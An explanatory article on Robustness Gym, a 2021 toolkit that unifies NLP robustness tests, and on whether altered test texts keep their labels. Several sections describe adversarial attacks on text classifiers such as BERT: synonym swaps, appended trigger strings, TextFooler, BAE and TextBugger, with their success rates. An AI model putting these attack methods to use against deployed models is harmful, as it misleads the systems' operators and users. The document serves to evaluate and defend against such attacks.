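# Robustness Gym: one interface for subpopulations, transformations, evaluation sets and adversarial attacks

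## Four kinds of robustness test and the separate tools that ran them

Robustness Gym is an open-source Python toolkit for testing systems that process written language, such as programs that judge whether a review is favourable, link a name in a news story to an encyclopedia entry, or summarize an article. Researchers at Stanford University, Salesforce Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill released it in January 2021. It measures robustness, meaning how well a model maintains its performance when inputs differ from the data used to train and test it. Tools for testing robustness already existed, but each handled only some kinds of test. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) designed Robustness Gym to put four kinds behind one interface.

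### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers usually split one collection of labelled examples in two. They train a language model on the larger part and report how often it gets the rest right. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), because the training and test examples come from the same source. The score is a fair forecast only if future inputs come from that source too, and often they don't. Goel and colleagues give the example of a system that picks out names in news articles. New people and companies keep appearing, and a score on last year's articles doesn't measure how well the system recognizes them.

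The score can also mislead when conditions have not changed since training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that held-out data contain the same biases as the training data. A shortcut that a model learned in training will therefore still work on the test.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that two models with nearly equal test scores can differ in ability. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. On the ordinary test the models scored 91.1% and 91.3%. The researchers then generated pairs of questions that differ in one word, such as a question about someone's life before becoming an agent and the same question with "after". BERT failed on every such pair and RoBERTa on none. The test is narrow and its sentences come from templates, so BERT's 100% failure rate doesn't indicate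 how often it would go wrong in a real service.

Those scores are accuracies, meaning the share of examples that the model labels correctly. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 reviews are favourable, a program that always answers "favourable" scores 90%. Evaluators therefore often report F1 as well. For a given class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes. The program that always answers "favourable" has an F1 of about 0.95 on favourable reviews and 0 on unfavourable ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

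### Natural language inference, the running example

Goel and colleagues illustrate most of their toolkit with natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The premise that two men are smiling is neutral towards the hypothesis that they are laughing at some cats, which could be true but doesn't follow from the premise.

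The best-known NLI dataset of the period was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 paid online workers saw captions of photographs without the photographs. For each one, a worker wrote a new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs, including 10,000 for tuning models and 10,000 for testing them.

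Even in a task this simple, the correct label depends on a convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they do not. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by tying both sentences to one scene. They also had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, including all the test pairs, and accepted a label if three of the five people agreed on it. They left the roughly 2% of pairs without such a majority out of their evaluations.

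### The four kinds of test

Goel and colleagues call each kind of test an "idiom", and they explain all four with film reviews from the website IMDB.

A **subpopulation** is a set of existing examples that share a property. Robustness Gym gives the example of reviews shorter than 50 words. The tester leaves the reviews unchanged and checks how the model scores on the short ones.

A **transformation** alters the inputs with a fixed rule or a model. The tester might replace words in the reviews with synonyms, or insert typing errors, and check whether the model being tested still responds correctly. This normally relies on label preservation, the assumption that the correct answer doesn't change when the review is altered.

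An **adversarial attack** searches for changes to an input that make a particular model fail. In the paper's example, someone has found that adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of reviews makes the model misclassify them. Adding the same string to every review is a fixed rule, like a transformation, but it counts as an attack because the attacker chose the string for its effect on that model.

An **evaluation set** is a separate dataset that the tester uses unchanged. The tester can use an existing dataset or write a new one, for instance by composing film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

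The authors say the list is not exhaustive. It sorts the robustness tests people ran in 2020, and that year's tools fit the categories only roughly.

### The tools of 2020

Goel and colleagues list two tools for subpopulations, Snorkel and Errudite. Snorkel creates training data quickly from rules and other imperfect sources of labels. Christopher Ré of Stanford worked on both Snorkel and Robustness Gym. Errudite (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) is an interactive tool for studying a model's errors. Its small query language lets a researcher define "long questions" as "questions of more than 20 tokens" (words or similar units of text) and collect every matching example.

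Errudite could also transform the subpopulations it selected, although the 2021 sorting places it under subpopulations alone. Wu and colleagues studied 192 errors in which a question-answering model had picked a wrong name, date or number of the same type as the right one. To test whether the wrong item had caused the error, they wrote a rule that replaced it in the text with a meaningless symbol. The model then answered 91 of the 192 questions correctly.

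The tool listed for transformations is nlpaug, a library by Edward Ma that alters text, for example by substituting synonyms or imitating typing errors.

Two frameworks were built specifically for adversarial attacks. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) break every attack into four parts. A goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, constraints rule out changes that would distort the text too much, a transformation proposes changes, and a search method chooses among them by querying the model. They rebuilt 16 published attacks from these parts. One attack changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", which flipped a sentiment model's prediction from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence. Users could also run the transformations without the search to produce extra training data, so TextAttack covered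 both transformations and attacks, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge in a note to their table.

The other framework, *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), came out that September with 12 attacks. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of attacks on Tibetan text, later rated the two frameworks as similar in function but complementary in the attacks they contain, so someone who wanted the full range would have needed both. Goel and colleagues also classify Dynabench under attacks. It is a platform where a community writes examples that are hard for current models.

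Under evaluation sets come the diagnostic sets of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, and CheckList, the tool that Ribeiro and colleagues built. CheckList is the worst fit in the whole table. Its users fill in a grid with language capabilities as rows (negation, names, the order of events and so on) and three types of test as columns:

- Minimum functionality tests are small sets of simple labelled examples, often from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of one batch of negation tests.
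- Invariance tests change an input in a way that should not matter, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline, and the tester expects the same prediction.
- Directional tests change an input in a way that should push the prediction one way. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive.

Of CheckList's three types of test, only minimum functionality tests are evaluation sets in the sense above. The other two alter existing inputs, so CheckList also ran transformations. As Goel and colleagues say, it did not run attacks.

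Three of these tools could each run two kinds of test, one of which was always transformations. According to their makers' descriptions, none could run all four.

### Three complaints about testing in practice

The January 2021 paper names three problems that this state of affairs caused for people who test models.

The authors call the first one the paradox of choice. A tester faces a great many possible tests, such as tests for gender bias or longer inputs, and has little help in deciding which to run next. In their view, CheckList and TextAttack give a lot of support for writing tests but little guidance on choosing them. This is somewhat unfair to CheckList, because Ribeiro and colleagues offer ten capabilities as a guide to what to test. In one of their user studies, practitioners with CheckList created about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many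 bugs. But CheckList gives no guidance on which tests to run first, or which ones suit a team with one week and no graphics processors.

Robustness Gym uses the term "idiomatic lock-in" for testers adopting a tool and then running only the kind of test it supports. A broad evaluation requires combining several tools, each with its own way of representing data. Overlaps among the tools reduce this problem, but a team that wanted scores on short reviews, on misspelled reviews and under attack still had to combine at least two programs.

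"Workflow fragmentation" means that results are scattered. According to Goel and colleagues, testers could save their work inside a tool, but the tools had no proper version numbers for tests and little support for sharing findings. CheckList users could already save test suites and share them with other teams, but nobody had a single record of results from several tools.

As evidence, Robustness Gym counts model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing language models. A model card is a free-form page that describes a model and has an entry for evaluation results. On 22 September 2020 the site held 3,301 models. Of these, 2,133 (64.6%) had a card, 922 (27.9%) had a card with any content, and 197 (6.0%) had a card with any evaluation information, or about one in five of the non-empty cards. There was little consistency in how people reported results, even for models trained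 on the same task.

The count covers evaluation of any kind, so at most 6.0% of models must have had published robustness results. Blank model cards omit even ordinary test accuracy, which takes a minute to copy in and needs no special software, so lack of interest would explain the figures about as well as fragmented tools.

### Two papers with one title

Karan Goel of Stanford and Nazneen Rajani of Salesforce Research conceived the toolkit and did most of the work with Jesse Vig, also of Salesforce Research. Mohit Bansal of UNC Chapel Hill and Ré gave guidance, and Salesforce funded the project through grants to Bansal and Ré. The January 2021 preprint has four more authors, all from Salesforce Research. Samson Tan and Jason Wu ran early experiments, and Stephan Zheng and Caiming Xiong gave feedback.

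In June 2021 a shorter paper with the same title appeared in the demonstrations track of NAACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics (Goel et al., 2021). It has six authors. The four people just named are thanked in the acknowledgements instead of being listed as authors, and Zachary Taschdjian of Salesforce Research was added. The paper describes little besides the software. It still discusses lock-in and fragmentation but omits the paradox of choice and the advice on choosing tests.

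It also leaves out all three studies that the January preprint presents as evidence that the toolkit is useful: a trial with the team behind Salesforce's sentiment system, a comparison of commercial and academic systems that link names to encyclopedia entries, and an analysis of seven summarization models. Readers need the preprint to judge those results.

### What "comparable" has to mean

According to the January abstract, practitioners can compare results from all four kinds of test "with just a few clicks", and according to the June paper, they can do it with a single click. Rajani told VentureBeat at the launch that the toolkit was a "one-stop-shop to run and compare" evaluation strategies. But comparing results can mean only seeing which of two numbers in a table is larger.

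In the stricter sense, two results are comparable if the examples, labels, metric and test procedure were the same, so that any difference in score can be attributed to the models. A problem with any one of the four can make results incomparable, and the older tools' developers had already run into several such problems.

Morris and colleagues complained that researchers tested their attacks on different data samples and target models, which made the attacks hard to compare fairly. A shared description of which examples to use is not enough to fix this. Wu and colleagues gave study participants the same published description of a type of error and asked them to collect the matching cases. The resulting groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all the model's errors.

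Even in a well-kept dataset like SNLI, the way a team handles missing labels affects the score. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the test pairs that have an agreed label. A team that leaves out the 2% of pairs without one, as Bowman and colleagues did, would report 90%, while a team that forgets to leave them out and counts them as errors would report about 88%. The choice of metric can make a far larger difference. The program that always answers "favourable" scored 90% by accuracy and 0.47 by macro-F1 on the same answers.

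The test procedure is hardest to standardize for adversarial attacks. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment model that was 77.3% accurate on unaltered text. Under five different attacks, its accuracy ranged from 2.23% to 64.57%, so a figure for "accuracy under attack" is meaningful only if the attack and its settings are specified. Because an attack searches for the weaknesses of a particular model, the same attack also produces different altered texts for different models. Two models can therefore be tested with the same procedure, but not on the same texts.

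A shared toolkit could help with all of this by fixing the examples, labels, metric and procedure for everyone, or it could leave those choices to each user and only make it faster to produce scores. Robustness Gym's design and the way people used it determine which of these it did.

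## How the shared interface builds a test set

Robustness Gym turns all four kinds of test into one type of object, the slice, which is any collection of examples for testing a model. Short reviews, misspelled reviews, attacked reviews and reviews from a different website all become tables of the same form, so the same code can score a model on any of them. The tester makes a slice in two stages, first computing and storing useful information about each example, then using that information to select or alter examples.

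### Loading the data and storing facts about it

The toolkit's `Dataset` class extends Hugging Face's datasets library, so a tester can load any dataset in that library by name. In the Robustness Gym documentation, one line of code loads BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. A tester can also load a file or type in a few examples. Each method produces a table with one row per example and one column for each kind of information, such as the text or the label.

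Functions that work on the table receive a batch (a few rows at a time) and a list of column names. According to Robustness Gym's *Quickstart*, the introductory page of the documentation, the names are passed separately because one dataset may keep its texts in a column called "text" and another in "sentence". The same word-counting function works on both, because the tester supplies the right name when calling it.

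Many tests need the same preliminary work. To find reviews that mention a person, a program must first split each review into tokens and work out which of them are names. Other tests need coreference resolution, which identifies the words that refer to the same person or thing. Goel and colleagues write that much of testers' effort goes into producing such side information, which can take a lot of computation, and putting it in a convenient format. They built CachedOperation to run a function over the dataset once and store each output next to its example.

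The function can do anything, as long as it returns a list with exactly one entry for each example in the batch. The toolkit includes ready-made operations for spaCy, Stanza and TextBlob, three open-source libraries that analyse text. When a tester applies the spaCy operation to a column, the toolkit stores spaCy's analysis of every text in it. Later functions can call `retrieve` to get only the part they need, such as the tokens of the first two examples.

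### Three return values and a worked example

A SliceBuilder is the component that turns a dataset into one or more slices. According to the *Quickstart*, testers call every SliceBuilder in the same way, with a dataset (or a batch) and a list of column names, and always get three things back:

- the dataset, in which each example now has a tag showing the slices it belongs to;
- a list of slices, each of which is itself a dataset;
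- a membership matrix with n rows and m columns, for n examples and m slices, in which the entry in row i and column j is 1 if example i is in slice j.

The *Quickstart* demonstrates this with a dataset of four sentences. A function splits each sentence at the spaces and counts the pieces. The tester passes this function and the intervals (0, 5) and (5, 10) to ScoreSubpopulation, a SliceBuilder that groups examples by score. The last two columns below are the resulting membership matrix.

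| Sentence | Words | Slice (0, 5) | Slice (5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person is walking | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| a person is running | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| a person is sitting | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| a person is walking on a street eating a bagel | 10 | 0 | 1 if the interval includes 10, otherwise 0 |

The last entry is uncertain because the long sentence's word count equals the upper end of its interval, and the *Quickstart* has no rule about end points. The second slice contains one sentence if intervals include their upper ends and is empty otherwise.

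The intervals probably include their upper ends, though the evidence isn't conclusive. The documentation describes the interval (0, 4) as covering texts with a length between 0 and 4, which most people would take to include 4. Testers can also ask for the interval from the 80th to the 100th percentile, which would leave out the longest text if upper ends were excluded.

If both ends of each interval are included, a five-word sentence belongs to both slices, because the example's two intervals meet at 5. The matrix can represent this, since a row may contain several 1s, but adding up the slice sizes counts that sentence twice.

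How the tester counts words matters at the same boundary. "A person is walking." has four tokens when split at spaces but five in spaCy, which treats the full stop as a separate token. Two teams could therefore get different slices from the same sentences and intervals.

The matrix lets a tester compute the score on every slice from a single run of the model. Let the matrix entry M(i, j) be 1 if example i is in slice j and 0 otherwise, and let c(i) be 1 if the model is right on example i and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy on slice j is the sum over i of M(i, j) × c(i), divided by the sum over i of M(i, j). If the model is right on every sentence except the one about sitting, its accuracy is 2/3 on the short sentences and 1/1 on the long one. An empty slice gives 0/0, which is undefined.

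The documentation's scoring loop runs the model again on each slice, so a text that belongs to two slices goes through the model twice. In the instructions for version 0.1.3, the last release, Goel and colleagues store the model's predictions in the table first and compute the accuracy from them.

### Percentile intervals and custom scores

NumTokensSubpopulation, the built-in SliceBuilder for length, accepts limits as token counts or percentages, so a tester doesn't need to know in advance what counts as a long text. The documentation combines (0, 4), (8, 12) and ("80%", "100%") in one list, where the last interval selects the longest fifth of the texts. The slices can overlap and need not cover the whole dataset. In a collection of mostly longer texts, a six-token text would fall into none of these three.

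Percentile limits depend on the dataset. With the same line of code, the longest tenth might start at 40 words in a set of tweets and at 1,500 in a set of news articles. Scores on "the longest 10%" can therefore be compared as measures of performance at a given length only if they come from the same dataset.

Ties are also a problem because a rule based only on score can't separate them. Three of the four sentences in the worked example have four words, so a slice of "the shortest 10%" would contain either three quarters of the dataset or nothing.

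ScoreSubpopulation accepts any function that returns one number per example, not only length. Goel and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, in which a user suspects that a model treats a premise and a hypothesis of similar length as a sign of entailment. The user writes a function that returns the absolute difference between the two lengths, and keeps the 10% of pairs with the largest differences. The earlier pair about a soccer game has a seven-word premise and a six-word hypothesis, so its score is 1 and it would probably be left out. If the suspicion is right, the model should miss many real entailments among the selected pairs.

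The tester doesn't have to write a function for simpler selections. HasPhrase, another built-in SliceBuilder, takes a list of words. Goel and colleagues use it to collect hypotheses that contain "her" or "she" as a first step in checking a model for gender bias.

### Wrappers for other people's tools

Transformations use the same call. The wrapper EasyDataAugmentation runs a published method of the same name, which replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words at random. If the tester asks for two versions, the call returns two slices, each an altered copy of the original dataset, along with the tagged dataset and a matrix. The matrix is of little use here because every example has a version in both slices, so by the definition above every entry should be 1 unless the method failed on some texts.

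The module index in Robustness Gym's documentation also lists transformations that use nlpaug, GPT-3 (OpenAI's text generator) and fairseq, a Facebook library that includes translation models. Testers can use translation models for backtranslation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back.

To run an attack, the tester gives the TextAttack wrapper the name of a published attack and the model under test. The documentation uses BAE, which rewrites a text with words that the language model BERT generates. The other kinds of builder don't need the model under test at this stage.

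The wrapper also leaves some glue code to the tester, who has to import a class from TextAttack and put the model inside it before Robustness Gym can start the attack.

Evaluation sets don't go through the SliceBuilder. The tester loads a dataset and declares it to be a slice, with no tags and no matrix. The common call therefore covers only subpopulations, transformations and attacks, and the slice is the only element that all four kinds of test share.

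Goel and colleagues list a wider range of builders than these. It includes rules of the form "if an example ends in 'ing', backtranslate it", hand-built slices such as a subpopulation of sarcastic texts, and evaluation sets that a model like GPT-3 writes from a few examples. They say these builders "will be available", so some were still planned.

### Chaining builders and recording where a slice came from

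Because a slice is itself a dataset, a tester can pass it to another SliceBuilder. The imagined user with the length-difference function does this with EasyDataAugmentation to get a larger test set.

The order of the steps can change the test set. Suppose a transformation adds "in the park" to the end of every sentence in the worked example. If a tester selects the sentences of up to five words and then applies the transformation, the result is three sentences of seven words each. If the transformation comes first, the sentences have 7, 7, 7 and 13 words, and the selection returns nothing. A label such as "short sentences, with a phrase added" would fit both procedures.

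Robustness Gym records the data source of each slice and the sequence of SliceBuilders that produced it. Most objects in the toolkit carry an identifier. For example, a tester can name a dataset "MyDataset", and the documentation's scoring code stores each result under its slice's identifier. Goel and colleagues intend these records to let someone who receives a TestBench, a named and versioned collection of slices, reproduce the analysis or redo it on other data.

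A record of this kind may not identify exactly which examples a slice contains. The word-counting function in the *Quickstart* is called `length`, and another team could give that name to a function that counts spaCy's tokens. Random transformations are a harder case, because two people who run EasyDataAugmentation separately with the same settings will normally get different texts. To test two models on the same examples, they need to exchange the finished slice as well as the record.

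### What the design saves

The clearest benefit of caching is that it avoids repeated computation. The SNLI test set has 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 sentences. If five SliceBuilders each ran spaCy on every sentence, spaCy would process 100,000 sentences. With a cache it processes 20,000, and a sixth builder adds none. The stored results take up space, but this is a minor drawback for slow analyses such as entity linking.

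Goel and colleagues give no timings when they describe the design, and the time saved by caching depends on the kind of test. Caching saves the most for subpopulations, because they leave the text unchanged and every builder can reuse the same stored analysis. Once a transformation changes a sentence, the stored tokens no longer match it, and a builder that needs the new tokens has to compute them. Most of the work in an attack is running the target model on one candidate text after another, and caching spaCy's output doesn't speed that up.

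The common call also saves programming time. A tester who has learned to run one SliceBuilder can run the others, and can write a new one by supplying a single function. Testers also avoid much of the work of converting data between tools' formats. Using Hugging Face's format helps too, since many researchers already kept their data and models in it.

These savings depend on the parts fitting together as the documentation describes, and in the early versions they often didn't.

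### Where the early versions broke

The *Quickstart* contains a failed demonstration of caching. The word-counting function in its first example splits the text every time it runs. The page calls this bad, because a program should split a text only once, and then tries to do the same job with a CachedOperation.

The new code defines a text-splitting function and wraps it in a CachedOperation, but never applies the operation to the dataset. The rewritten `length` function calls `retrieve`, but passes it a processing step that always returns an empty list, then ignores the result. Its last line splits the text again, as before. A reader who got this code to run would see the correct lengths of 4, 4, 4 and 10, with no sign that the cache was not used.

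To repair the example, a programmer would have to run the operation on the dataset and make `length` count the stored tokens. Even that might not have worked at the time. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / robustness-gym/robustness-gym issues and pull requests*, a public index of the project's bug reports and code changes, includes a report (issue 33) that cached operations were not available inside the scoring function of ScoreSubpopulation. The *Quickstart* example is meant to show cached operations being used in a scoring function, and Goel and colleagues separated caching from slice-building to allow this use.

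In issue 72, a user reported that in version 0.0.3 the SliceBuilder method for processing a whole dataset did not return the dataset, the slices and the membership matrix. Code that follows the *Quickstart* unpacks those three values and would fail without them.

Ecosyste.ms lists both issues as closed, so someone probably fixed or answered them. Bugs are normal in version 0.0.3 software, and the documentation included a warning to "expect rough edges". These two matter more than most because they affected the connections between components, which were the toolkit's addition to existing tools.

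Other early reports concern the same connections. One user got an error saying that the column "question" was missing from a batch whose columns were "train" and "validation". Those are the usual names for the parts of a dataset, so the user had probably passed in all the parts where the toolkit expected one. Another user got a type error when creating a subpopulation.

The January 2021 paper and the *Quickstart* also differ on what a SliceBuilder call returns. The paper's HasPhrase example assigns the result to a single variable, `slices`. If the SliceBuilder behaves as the *Quickstart* describes, that variable would hold all three return values, and Python would raise no error until a later line tried to use them as a list of slices.

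By version 0.1.3, the developers had moved the toolkit onto Meerkat, a data library that handles images and video as well as text. The instructions now used `DataPanel` instead of `Dataset`, and the call returned only the slices and the matrix. A script written to unpack three values would fail at that line. It might also fail earlier, because later users reported that they could not import `Dataset` at all.

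The move also left a gap in how the toolkit covers the four kinds of test. An account in the name of Jesse Vig, one of the toolkit's main developers, reported that transformations were not being added to the slices in a DevBench, the working collection of slices that the 0.1.3 instructions use. Ecosyste.ms lists the report as open.

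## What a subpopulation, a transformation, an attack and an evaluation set each assume

Robustness Gym scores a model on every slice by comparing its answers with the stored labels. The score is meaningful only if each label is correct for its text, and the reason to expect correct labels differs among the four kinds of test.

### Four formulas

Write an example as a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is its label, and let D be the original dataset. In natural language inference, x consists of a premise and a hypothesis. Let f be the model under test, so that f(x) is its answer. The four kinds of test build a slice S as follows:

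- Subpopulation: S = {(x, y) in D : a ≤ g(x, y) ≤ b}. Here g is a score function, such as length, and a and b are the ends of the interval.
- Transformation: S = {(T(x), y) : (x, y) in D}. The rule T rewrites the input, and the label stays as it was.
- Adversarial attack: S = {(A(x, y; f), y) : (x, y) in D}. The search A also rewrites the input, but it uses the answers of f to choose the rewriting.
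- Evaluation set: S = D′, a separate collection with its own inputs and labels.

Let y*(x) be the answer that careful people would give for x. A transformation T assumes label preservation, meaning that y*(T(x)) = y*(x), and an attack A assumes that y*(A(x)) = y*(x). Subpopulations don't need this assumption because the text doesn't change, and evaluation sets don't need it because their labels are for the new texts.

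Since nobody can compute y*, testers often check whether the meaning has changed instead, which doesn't settle whether the correct label has changed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label. The reverse is easy to produce in NLI. Changing "coat" to "jacket" in both the premise and the hypothesis changes the meaning but usually not the relation between the sentences.

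### One pair through all four tests

The premise "The man at the bus stop is not wearing a coat" entails the hypothesis "The man at the bus stop has no coat on", so the label is entailment.

A subpopulation might keep the examples where g, the number of times "not" appears in the premise, is at least 1. The examples are unchanged, so their labels are as reliable as before. The tester assumes that a low score on this slice reflects difficulty with "not". But premises that contain "not" may also be longer than average or belong more often to contradictions, and either could lower the score.

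The function g can also depend on a model. If a tester selects the examples that f got wrong, f scores 0% on that slice by construction, and almost any other model will look better. Goel and colleagues list a milder case, a subpopulation of texts with high perplexity, which are those a language model assigns low probability. The slice therefore changes with the language model used.

Suppose the transformation T deletes one word of the premise at random, a simplified version of one of the operations in EasyDataAugmentation. The premise has eleven words, so there are eleven possible results. Deleting "not" makes the premise "The man at the bus stop is wearing a coat", and the correct label becomes contradiction. Deleting "wearing" leaves "The man at the bus stop is not a coat", which implies nothing about his clothes. Deleting "coat" leaves an incomplete sentence that no longer supports the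 hypothesis. A generous reader would still accept entailment for the other eight.

The slice stores "entailment" for all eleven. A model that read every altered premise correctly would score 8/11, or 73%, while a model that ignored the deletions would score 100%. Wrong labels of this kind penalize the models that read most carefully. If a transformation changes the correct answer for a share e of the examples but the labels stay the same, a perfect model scores 1 − e and a model that always repeats the old correct answer scores 1.

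*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 text changes. One of them avoids the problem by dropping common short words such as "the" but keeping negations, question words and words that carry logic.

An attack needs a target model, here f. Suppose f answers "entailment" on the original pair. The search replaces single words and finds that f answers "neutral" when "sporting" replaces "wearing". The stored label is still right, so this is a real failure. But suppose the search first replaces "coat" with "jacket", in the premise only. A man who isn't wearing a jacket may be wearing an overcoat, so the correct label is now neutral. If f answers "neutral", it is right, but the search counts this as a success and stops.

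Label errors are more dangerous in an attack than in a random transformation, because the search keeps only changes that make the model's answer differ from the stored label. Suppose each candidate change has an independent 5% chance of altering the correct answer, and the search may try 50 candidates. Even against a model that never makes a mistake, the attack would appear to succeed on about 92% of examples (1 − 0.95^50).

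An evaluation set doesn't include the original pair. A tester might write the premise "Nobody in the queue has an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A woman in the queue is opening her umbrella", and label the pair a contradiction. The label is sound if the tester followed the same convention as the people who labelled the training data. As with the boats in the Pacific and the Atlantic, a labeller who thought of two different queues would choose neutral.

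| Kind of test | Where the label comes from | Does the slice depend on a model? | Does each example have an unaltered twin? | What a lower score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | The original dataset | Only if g uses a model's output | No | The model does worse on examples with this property, because of the property or of something that accompanies it |
| Transformation | Copied from the original example | Not on the tested model, though a language model may do the rewriting | Yes | The change confuses the model, or the change altered the correct answer |
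| Adversarial attack | Copied from the original example | Yes, on the target | Yes | For the target, the search found failures or altered the correct answer; for other models, the target's failures carry over |
| Evaluation set | Whoever wrote or labelled the new set | Only if the writers worked against a model | Usually not | The new data are harder, unlike the training data, or labelled by another convention |

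Matching altered examples row by row with their originals lets a tester count individual changes instead of comparing two averages. One of Tran's transformations swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". On every model he tried, around fifty answers changed but accuracy stayed almost the same, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A table of accuracies by slice would not show this effect.

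### How often altered texts keep their labels

The share e can be close to zero or close to a half, depending mostly on how the tester makes the change.

The best recent figure for NLI comes from *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025), which took a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis and replaced it with the same new word in both. Language models suggested the new words. A suggestion was kept only if the models rated it more probable in that position than the original word, it was the same part of speech, and it did not already occur in the sentence. The probability condition was the strictest and left only 10–30% of the suggestions.

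One of the three then rated 100 new pairs from SNLI and 100 from each of two parts of MNLI, a similar corpus drawn from several genres of writing. The pass rate was 91% for SNLI, and 100% and 98% for the MNLI parts. The SNLI pairs that failed did so on fluency, and all 100 SNLI pairs got the top score for keeping the relation between their sentences. That is a very good result, but the rater had helped to design the method, and a sample of 100 without an error is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. For comparison, Zgreabăn and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found an error rate of about 44% in automatically altered NLI pairs.

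Negating something in a text often changes its correct label, so copying the old label is often wrong. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, had GPT-4o make 17 kinds of small changes to the test data of four classification tasks, with about 100 altered texts for each kind and task. They then paid people to label the altered texts without seeing the old labels. Negation changed the correct label in 53% of cases for sentiment, 49% for deciding whom a pronoun refers to, and 41% for spotting contradictions in a dialogue.

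Otmakhova and colleagues scored models against the new labels, so their slices have the form (T(x), y′), where y′ is the new label. This also let them catch models that ignored a change and repeated their old answer. With copied labels, those models would have counted as robust. When the team negated a condition in school mathematics problems, the five language models switched between right and wrong answers on an average of 12.8% of the problems, compared with 2.9% across all kinds of change. The team interpreted this as a failure to take the reversed condition into account. The crowdworkers' checks cost €7,233 in total, a little over a euro for each altered text kept for the four tasks.

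Cheaper checks use a language model as judge. Tran gave Llama-3.3-70B 313 pairs of original and altered text and asked whether they meant the same. The mean share of "same" answers was 0.67 for changes he considers natural and harmless. It was 1.00 for formatting, 0.74 for changes to words, and 0.15 for changes that alter the task on purpose. All 313 pairs came from six original texts, so the results are better evidence that the check can distinguish harmless changes from task-altering ones than that any one change is safe. The check also tests only whether the meaning stays the same, and the "jacket" example changes the meaning but keeps its label.

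### Adversarial GLUE's check on attacks

Attacks do much worse than hand-designed transformations, as expected from the argument about searching. The largest early check is *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of attacked texts for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The paper lists Robustness Gym, TextAttack and OpenAttack as toolkits in which the quality of the altered inputs is hard to guarantee.

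They ran eight automatic attacks and filtered the output in two steps. First, a program removed texts that fooled only one of the three target models and texts in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. For attacks on whole sentences, it kept the texts most similar to the originals. Then five crowdworkers, who had each scored at least 85% on a training test, labelled each remaining text. A text stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

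On MNLI, the eight attacks had an average success rate of 65.5% before filtering and 3.8% when only texts that passed the filter are counted. The success rate is the share of inputs that a model gets right before the attack and wrong after it. Filtering also changed the ranking of the attacks. T3, which alters a numerical representation of a sentence's syntax tree and generates a new sentence from it, had the highest rate before filtering, 91.2%, and fell to 3.4%. TextBugger, which mostly inserts typing errors, fell from 69.4% to 8.9% but moved into first place.

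Wang and colleagues summarize this as around 90% of attacked texts changing the meaning or misleading the annotators, but their own breakdown doesn't support that wording. The program removed 60–80% of the texts before anyone read them, largely because they didn't fool the other models, and such texts can still have valid labels. Of the texts that people read, 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20–30% because they agreed on a different label. If both shares refer to the same total, 50–70% of these texts failed.

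Even this measure is slightly harsh on the attacks, because some unaltered texts would fail it too. Some original SNLI pairs had no agreed label when only three of five annotators had to agree, and this measure requires four. The figure for a clearly changed label is 20–30%, still far too high to ignore in a test set.

Newer attacks can still change a text's meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human raters judged that 7% of the attacked texts kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. This was a hard case, since nearly all the texts came from attacks on a model trained to resist attacks. But the paper's explanation also applies to BAE, the attack in Robustness Gym's documentation. Both attacks take replacement words from a language model that fills gaps in a sentence, and a word that fits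 the gap well can be an antonym.

### What happens when attacks must meet the same conditions

If much of an attack's success comes from bad texts, stricter conditions on the texts should reduce it. Morris and colleagues, several of whom also built TextAttack, tested this. They set out four kinds of condition an attacked text may have to meet: it should keep the original meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original at the character level, and not look tampered with.

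TextFooler and GeneticAttack are two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms. Readers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the model's switch from positive to negative counted as a success. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before.

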